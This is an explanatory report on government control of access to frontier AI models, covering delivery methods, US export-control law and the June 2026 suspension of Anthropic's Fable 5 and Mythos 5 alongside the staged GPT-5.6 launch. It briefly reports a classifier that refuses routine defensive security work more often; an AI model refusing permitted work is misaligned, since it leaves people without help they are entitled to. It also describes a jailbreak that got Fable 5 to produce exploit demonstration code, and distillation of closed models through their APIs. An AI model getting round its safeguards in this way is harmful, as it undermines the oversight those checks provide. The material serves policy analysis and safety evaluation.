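# Government control of access to frontier AI models: closed APIs, open weights and cutoffs for foreign users

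## How frontier models reach their users, and how a state can intervene

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China make almost all of them, and people in most other countries depend on those companies for software, analysis and a growing share of office work. For some years the main obstacles to getting such a model were its price and the computers it needed. In 2026 governments added another. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes states that want a say in when models are released, who can use them and which abilities stay off limits. How much control a state can have depends on how the model reaches the user. A firm that sends its questions to a data centre in Virginia can lose access overnight, while a firm that runs a copy on its own computers is much harder to cut off.

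### Weights and requests

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers a little at a time until the model predicts text well. The numbers then stay fixed and determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and the matching software can run the model, and can copy it like any other file.

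The largest open model from a Chinese laboratory in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard disk. But running the model at a useful speed requires holding the weights in the fast memory of many specialised chips at once.

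The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself or places copies with a few cloud companies, and everyone else can only send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. People send them through an app, and a company's software sends them through an application programming interface (API).

In outline, a customer's text travels encrypted to a data centre, where the provider's software decrypts it and checks the account. Filters may screen the text for forbidden purposes. Chips that hold the weights then compute the answer, a fragment of a word at a time. Further filters may screen the answer, which then goes back to the customer. The customer never receives any part of the weights, but the provider handles the full text of the question and answer and can keep both. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, requires 30-day retention of customer data for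 its model Fable 5 so that it can study attempts to get round the filters (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

Whoever runs the model can refuse a single request, close an account or withdraw the model from everyone. They can also offer a less filtered version to selected customers. Amazon's cloud company AWS began selling Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. AWS (2026) explained that a second product, Claude Mythos 5, was the same model without the safety classifiers, which are filters of the kind just described, and that only a small group of customers could get it.

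An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) places such models on a gradient that starts with models nobody outside the developer can use, and notes that people with the weights can run a model outside the developer's app or API and adapt it to new purposes. "Open source" is a stricter term, because its standard definition also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included that account, so users can run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them.

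### Four forms of delivery

In practice a frontier model reaches its users in four ways, and they differ in who could turn it off.

| Form of delivery | Who holds the weights | Who can stop the service | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API or app | The developer | The developer, or a state with power over it | Hours |
| A closed model sold through a cloud company | The developer and the cloud company | Either company, or a state with power over either | Hours |
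| An open-weight model run by a hosting company | The host, and anyone else with a copy | The host, or a state with power over it | Hours at that host; other hosts can carry on |
| Self-hosting (downloaded weights on computers the user owns or rents) | The user | The user, the owner of any rented computers, or the state where the computers stand | No remote switch on owned computers; hours or days on rented ones |

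The "hours" in the first two rows come from the US order of 12 June 2026, which suspended two Claude models for foreign nationals. Anthropic received the order by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and announced the same day that it was removing both models for all users. *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), from the outage tracker Pingoru, includes an AWS notice logged at 01:26 UTC on 13 June, four hours and five minutes after the letter arrived. AWS said in the notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

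Buying a closed model through AWS did not protect customers from the cutoff, even though AWS runs its own copy. According to AWS's *Data protection*, on Bedrock, its service for selling access to models, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that its own staff operate, one per developer in each region. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, the customers' prompts or the answers. This separation helps protect privacy, but AWS still withdrew the models when the developer asked, in European and Asian regions as well as American ones. Using a data centre close to home affects where the text goes but does not change who can switch the model off.

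Even privacy terms vary by model, so buyers have to check them for each one. AWS (2026) reports that Anthropic has made the later Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", a category with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access that apply wherever a customer buys it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers in one safeguards programme are exempt from retention until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days. AWS does not pass this traffic to the developer. If a customer lets AWS distribute requests across regions, the retained text stays in the region that processed the request, which may not be the one the customer chose. AWS also sells the same Claude models through Claude Platform on AWS, so a firm that buys Claude through Amazon could be under either arrangement.

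A hosting company can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on its own chips and sell access through an API. To the customer this feels just like using a closed model, and the host sees the requests and can refuse them. But if one host stops, another can offer the same weights, and the customer mostly has to change an address and a contract. Hosting open-weight models is now a large business. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, were all Chinese and all open-weight. A user who reaches an open-weight model through its developer's own app is still in the first row of the table, because the developer can cut off access. That user's only advantage over the user of a closed model is being able to get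 the same model elsewhere.

Self-hosting a model removes the outside provider. Nobody else needs to see the requests, and running the weights does not in itself tell the developer anything. Many companies still refuse to use Chinese models, even on their own machines, according to the researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI. Some worry that the developer has tampered with what the model will write, and no current technique can rule that out without the training data, though Lambert thinks the models are probably safe. The more common obstacle is size. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among Hugging Face downloads where the model's size is known, models above 100 billion parameters account for 1% and models under one billion account for 83%. Most downloads are therefore of models far below the frontier. An organisation that wants a frontier-class model under its own control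 will often rent the computers, whose owner can then stop it from running the model.

### Where the leading models come from

As of early December 2026, the best closed models are American and the best open-weight model is Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models across time. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, led the American open-weight models with 323. These scores are for publicly available models, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same levels earlier with private models.

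*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American frontier companies and a changing group of dozens in China. Most of the Chinese laboratories publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, and they charge far less than their foreign competitors. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives list prices per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $50 for Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 also scored higher on a test of web-page design.

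So a user in a third country tends to depend on the United States for services and on China for model files. There are exceptions, such as Ergo, and it is not always clear which country a file comes from. In March 2026 Luong counted over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, which other people had made by altering or further training them. By the autumn report there were more than 170,000. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of the year were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. Some of these adaptations were slight, such as converting a file to suit a particular chip.

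### Export control

The June order was based on export control law, which requires anyone sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons to first get a government's permission, called a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). China has its own export controls, under which its Ministry of Commerce licenses exports of listed technologies.

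DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, reproducing text from the EAR, defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. The examples include blueprints, drawings, photographs, formulae and engineering specifications, as well as "models", evidently in the older engineering sense. The Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country.

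That second kind is called a deemed export, because the law treats the release as an export to the person's own country. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* names universities, biochemical firms and the computer industry as typical licence applicants. US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons for this purpose. A release can happen through demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for its researchers. Material that is already public mostly falls outside the system, and BIS lists publicly available technology and software among the things the EAR do not cover.

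Export controls are designed for transfers that happen at a definite moment, such as when a machine tool leaves the port or an engineer shows a foreign colleague a drawing. Requiring a licence beforehand makes sense because no one can undo the disclosure. API answers fit these rules poorly, since the model stays in its data centre and only text crosses the border. The text might itself be controlled technology if a customer asked how to build a listed item and got a usable reply, but a summary of a lease is not, and the provider cannot apply for a licence for each answer. BIS revised its definitions in 2016 to address electronic transmission and storage, which helped with engineering files in the cloud. A service that writes new text on demand for millions of strangers is even less like the transfers the rules were designed for.

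Export law depends on nationality, but an API provider ordinarily knows only a customer's email address, payment method and network location. The June order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no settled practice to follow, since Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

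### Use and possession

A state that wants to keep a model from someone can control use of the model by acting on whoever runs it, or control possession of its weights by deciding who gets a copy.

Control of use works as long as the user needs someone else's computers. The state can impose it after the model is on sale, lift it later, and in principle limit it to certain customers or abilities. The split between Fable and Mythos is an example of a provider setting such limits for its own reasons. The control can be only as precise as the provider's knowledge of its customers. The state must also have power over the provider, as the United States does over the providers of the leading closed models.

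A government that wants to control who possesses a model has to act before the developer publishes the weights, by forbidding publication or attaching conditions. Afterwards, copies sit on disks in many countries, and no order to the developer will bring them back. As Meinhardt and colleagues observe, anyone with enough computing power can run an open model, so no central source records its spread. The developer's government can still hold back the next version, but power over the existing copies passes largely to the governments of the places where the computers are located. Those governments can order a local host to stop or forbid local firms to use the model. For a user abroad, the government that could interrupt the service is then usually the user's own rather than the developer's.

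Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which passes on part of the first model's ability. Someone with only API access can put a large number of questions to a closed model, collect the replies and train a smaller or weaker model on them. The distiller owns the resulting weights and keeps them even if the API is later cut off. Collecting the replies leaves traces in the provider's logs, so the provider can look for distillation and close the accounts involved. But if a government guards the weights and leaves the API open to foreigners, they can still obtain some of the model's ability through distillation.

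## What happened when the US restricted two companies' models in June 2026

In June 2026 the United States used its power over American AI providers twice. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an order, after which Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI launched its new GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies. By 9 July both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale. The two cases differ in most of the ways that matter to customers, including how much warning there was and whether anyone lost a tool they were already using.

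### The release and the order

Anthropic and the government had been arguing about access to these models for some weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. In April Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 American technology and finance companies through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. It thought the model was too good at finding such flaws to sell openly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American companies then joined, and that the administration approved a further 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added some 50 others. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China, which the company denied. Anthropic ended the company's access when the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us*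 (2026) reported that, according to the White House, officials had threatened export controls first. A source close to Anthropic said it had acted without any such threat.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection.

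Two days later, during a call with White House officials about another subject, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards). The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

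The two sides give different accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no details. The models stayed up, and the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm.

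Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times carried its account in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence "until further notice" before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person, wherever located. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not say why the restriction was necessary. He cited rules that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. By about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5, a little over three days after its release.

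### Why Americans lost access as well

The order was aimed at foreigners, but complying with it would also have affected American customers. The letter covered foreign persons inside the United States too, so blocking foreign network addresses would not have been enough. Such a filter would let through a French engineer on a work visa in Texas and shut out an American on holiday in Lisbon. To comply exactly, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship or immigration status of every user, including the employees of its business customers, whom it may know only as traffic on a company account.

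Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the full shutdown to the order taking effect immediately and the company having no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic had hours to act and faced criminal penalties for getting it wrong. Officials had also asked for a total shutdown at 1 pm, and nobody has described a nationality check that Anthropic could have put in place that evening. Andrew Reddie, a security researcher at Berkeley, allows that closing the models to everyone may also have served a political purpose (Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). That is possible, since a total shutdown made the order far more visible.

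All of Anthropic's other models remained available to both foreigners and Americans, including Claude Opus 4.8, its most recent model outside the Mythos family. Fable 5 customers therefore kept their accounts and could switch to a weaker Anthropic model, though they had to do so immediately, on a Friday night.

### The dispute over the grounds

Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them, but there was disagreement over how much this mattered.

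The company argued that the bypass was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. When it ran the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. Withholding an American model does not keep an ability from China if a Chinese model already has it.

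Anthropic also distinguished between a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The company had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It said Amazon's finding fell within this margin.

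Anthropic ran these retests itself and had a lot of money at stake in the result, but outside opinion mostly supported the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report, and said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

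Officials gave several reasons for the order, only some of which concerned the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

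Other officials complained mainly about Anthropic's attitude. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one said the company had not taken the request seriously and had lost the government's trust. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had presented the release as the first test of a new executive order on AI, which set up voluntary pre-release testing. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details to act on.

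In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a House committee a more formal explanation of the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

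Kessler also explained how the department could move so fast. It had used an "is-informed" letter, by which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for named exports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they need not sign off on such a letter, and no interagency review took place. (Whether the underlying rules reach a model behind an API is a separate legal question.)

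The government has not published the evaluation that Kessler described, so outsiders cannot tell when CAISI made it or what it found. The timing raises questions about his account. If the evaluation was ready before 9 June, it is odd that nobody objected to the release. If it came later, the government had three days to complete it. Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had apparently prompted the order.

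The retests showed that this particular output was nothing special, but they did not address all of the government's concerns. Officials could reply that the filters protect a model that, by Anthropic's own description, finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Even a trivial hole in the filters is then some evidence of how they would hold up against a determined attacker. The strength of that evidence is a technical question, and thousands of hours of testing that found no universal jailbreak count for more than one borderline case. Based on public information, Anthropic had the stronger argument about the bypass. The government may have had a better argument about the model itself, but it has not made that argument publicly.

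### How access came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On Thursday, Politico reported that a deal was being prepared, and an Anthropic executive in Seoul told reporters that the models would return within days. No one regained any access until eight days later.

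On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Access depended on the organisation rather than each person's nationality, so a foreign engineer at a listed company could use the model like any other employee there.

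The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government cared mainly about knowing who the users were. But it went only to American organisations, which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. About 200 firms had had Mythos access earlier in the month, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Glasswing partners abroad were still waiting on 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

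Fable 5 returned to users worldwide through Anthropic's own apps and API on 1 July, between 18 and 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic gave no date for AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, promising only to restore access as quickly as possible.

The main technical change was a new safety classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how much more often. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* noted that security professionals had already complained about Fable 5 refusing routine defensive work. When the classifier stops a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same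 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's retests, so the classifier probably does little to hinder attackers.

The other terms concern future models. Anthropic promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and give it reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research.

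Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's retests are right. If officials and the company had shared such a scale on 11 June, they would at least have been judging the discovery by the same criteria.

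In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman in Reuters. Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future models thus became a condition of selling its current ones.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and chief executive Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI did not expect the government to approve customers one by one.

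The request came from the White House's science and technology policy office and from the National Cyber Director's office, which is also part of the White House. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's own tests put the strongest version, Sol, below the level the company calls critical. Sol found flaws in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

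On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI sent names to the government, which responded with feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Neither side published the criteria. The restriction did not depend on nationality, so American and foreign companies outside the list were treated the same.

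OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for the 9th and began widening the preview worldwide. The limited phase had lasted 13 days. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not name any. He said government testing was good as long as it was understandable, fair and quick, and he expected the next round to go more smoothly (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

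A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had given OpenAI permission to launch. A White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide on releases. That may well be right legally, since nobody has pointed to an order that bound OpenAI, but it is harder to reconcile with a launch in which the government reviewed the customers one by one.

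### The two cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Export control letter from the Commerce Department, with civil and criminal penalties | Request from two White House offices |
| Notice to the company | A 90-minute demand by telephone, then a letter with immediate effect | About a month of talks, though the final limits came as a surprise |
| Notice to customers | None | The model was not yet on general sale |
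| Users affected | All existing users, American and foreign | Everyone outside about 20 approved companies |
| Duration | 12 June to 1 July for Fable 5; about two weeks for the first Mythos 5 users | 26 June to 9 July |
| How it ended | New classifier, commitments, and a right to reimpose the controls | Further testing and unspecified changes |

The difference in timing mattered most to customers, because withdrawing a model can stop work already under way, while releasing it late delays their plans. Anthropic's customers had three days to build Fable 5 into their work and then lost it within an evening. Almost all of OpenAI's customers had to wait for GPT-5.6, which they had never had. Some early testers do seem to have lost access to it, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the head of one chatbot company complained in July about losing access for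 a while.

After the Anthropic letter, the government could get much of the effect of an order by making a request. OpenAI could in principle have refused its request, but it received it less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best product for resisting one. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that its ultimate effect would be to stop companies from defying the White House. When asked how a voluntary system could bring in the next laboratory, Kessler similarly told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out.

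Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models, and some critics saw the June letter as punishment, which Sacks denied. The restrictions on OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, made it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the only reason for the letter. Hostility may still explain part of the difference in treatment. The government asked OpenAI before the launch and gave it weeks to negotiate, but it asked Anthropic after the launch and gave it 90 minutes.

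### How likely is another case?

Two cases are too few to estimate how often such restrictions happen, because the rate depends mostly on the period chosen. It is two a year if we count only 2026, but one every two years if we count the four years since ChatGPT came out. The cases are also not independent. Both happened in the same month under the same administration, while officials were still designing their system for testing new models, and both arose from alarm about the same ability.

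The number of cutoffs is uncertain. The South Korean company that lost Mythos in the spring was also cut off at the request of the US government. That case is in neither column of the table because it involved one customer and no published order. The public knows of it only because of the dispute that followed, and there may be other cases like it.

Expert predictions at the time were inaccurate. On 16 June the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic and the administration would settle within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later. They took two weeks to settle, and the next restriction, which applied to OpenAI, came in less than two weeks.

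Both cases involved American companies' newest and strongest models, just before release or within days of it, and in both the worry was cyberattack. The government did not restrict older models in either case. An official told Axios that other models then on the market did not worry the administration, but that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. Someone who depends on last year's model therefore has less to fear from this kind of intervention than someone who switches to each new model on the day it appears. It is unclear from these two cases whether a trade dispute or a war would lead a government to cut off older models too.

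Early testing could make another sudden withdrawal less likely, because officials who have seen a model before its release have fewer reasons to recall it afterwards, but it also makes delays before release more likely. The extent of the testing is hard to judge because the administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic has continued the Fable line since the June order, releasing Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

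The length of the two restrictions is also weak evidence about future ones. Both ended within three weeks because each company had strong reasons to settle and found terms the government would accept. Foreign customers had no part in those talks. If a future dispute is about the customers or their country, the provider may have nothing to offer that would end it.

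## Working out which models US export law reaches

Anthropic resolved the June letter through negotiation, so no judge has decided whether the Commerce Department had the power to send it. That still matters to users abroad, because the department could send a similar letter about another model at any time. Its power to do so depends on whether the model is an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether giving someone access to it counts as an export, whether the rules cover the person who gets access, and whether an exclusion applies. For a closed model behind an API, most of the doubt is about whether access counts as an export, while for published weights the exclusion resolves nearly all of the doubt.

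### Is a model a controlled item?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to goods, software and technology, and few commercial products in the United States fall outside them. An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a licence. Items not on the control list kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can go to most countries without one, though not to embargoed destinations or for certain forbidden uses. But because these items are subject to the EAR, BIS can impose a licence requirement on them later.

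The weights of a closed model very probably count as technology under US export law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likewise argues that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. BIS evidently took the same view in January 2025, when it put the weights of some closed models on the control list as entry 4E091, where the "E" stands for technology.

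Lutnick's letter went further by requiring a licence for the two Claude models themselves. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word's use there back to at least 1996. The definition also requires that technology be necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick named no such item. Commerce could fix these faults by drafting its next letter more carefully, but it would have more trouble showing that an API customer receives an export.

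### Is giving access an export?

A licence requirement applies only when somebody exports an item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. While customers used Fable 5, its weights stayed in the data centres of Anthropic and its cloud partners. The letter therefore covered foreign customers only if answering a prompt from abroad counted as exporting the model, and answering a foreigner's prompt inside the United States counted as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release", meaning the foreign person actually receives technology or source code.

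For years BIS had told companies that remote use was not an export. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a company's question, concluding that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley, reports that BIS confirmed this in 2014. Wiley also reports that, in BIS's view, a company could run commercial software on an American server and let people abroad use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown adds an opinion from 2011 and notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

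An ordinary API customer fits that description almost exactly, which is a strong but not conclusive argument against the letter. An advisory opinion is not a regulation, BIS can change its position, and software in 2014 did not write exploit code on request. Still, an agency that drops a position on which a whole industry relies would normally announce and explain the change, and Lutnick's letter did neither.

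Foreigners inside the United States have an even better argument, based on BIS's 2016 rewrite of its definitions. BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology. As Harvard Law Review points out, a Fable user sees no weights, architecture or source code. Without a release there is no deemed export, so if using Fable released nothing, Commerce had no authority over foreign nationals who used it in the United States.

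The treatment of object code supports this. Programmers write source code, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes, with effort, work back from it to the source. But Wiley notes that BIS does treat sending object code abroad, or offering it there for download, as an export. The comparison is therefore more helpful to foreigners in the United States than to those abroad.

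A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of an item through a network connection, including the internet (summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*). The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*), and it was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August (PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*). Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but fairly weak, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The bill's potential effect matters more, because foreign API users will largely lose their best argument if the Senate passes it and the president signs it.

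### The case for the letter

Commerce has not published a legal defence of its theory, but lawyers have worked out two that it might use.

One argument relies on distillation. If customers can copy part of a model's ability through its answers, access arguably releases part of the technology. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce will probably argue this, and it would have good evidence, since Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied its models' abilities in this way. The legal argument is still weak. Distillation takes deliberate effort and a massive number of queries, and a customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet learns nothing about how to build Claude. BIS's own position is that the mere possibility of extracting something is not a release. At most, the theory would justify controlling the bulk collection of answers, and even a distiller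 gets only an imitation of the model, not the original weights.

Rozenshtein offers the other theory, that a model's answers may themselves be subject to export controls. If software for conducting cyberattacks is a controlled item, then a model's working instructions for building it may be controlled technology. The provider has plainly sent those instructions to the user, so this theory doesn't require a broad reading of the word "release".

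This is the government's best argument, and it would probably support a rule against giving foreigners certain kinds of answer, but it does not justify the June letter. Lutnick put a licence requirement on the models without specifying any class of output or any controlled item that the outputs would help to build. Most answers contain nothing close to controlled technology. The dangerous ones did not yet exist when he signed the letter, so they look like another case of potential access. Rozenshtein recognises that a ban on all foreign use would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The dispute over Amazon's jailbreak was about whether those filters could be trusted.

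### The authorities in the letter, and whom they cover

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. It lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, which is useful when a technology develops faster than the control list is updated. A frontier model is a natural candidate. But the provision concerns controlling exports, and it does not make remote use of a model an export.

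The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters dealt with particular customers in China who might be involved in weapons programmes, and they often came before a public rule. The article calls the worldwide breadth of the June letter unprecedented.

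Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave some public basis for the worry about military intelligence. The problem is the order's worldwide scope. The best defence of that scope is that a Russian officer can open or borrow an account from Toronto, and Anthropic had no way of noticing. But the same could be said of almost any online service, and if a risk of diversion somewhere justified a licence requirement everywhere, there would be little point in having a list of countries in section 744.22. The argument would be more convincing for an order that required identity checks, or for a short emergency measure, than for one that applied "until further notice".

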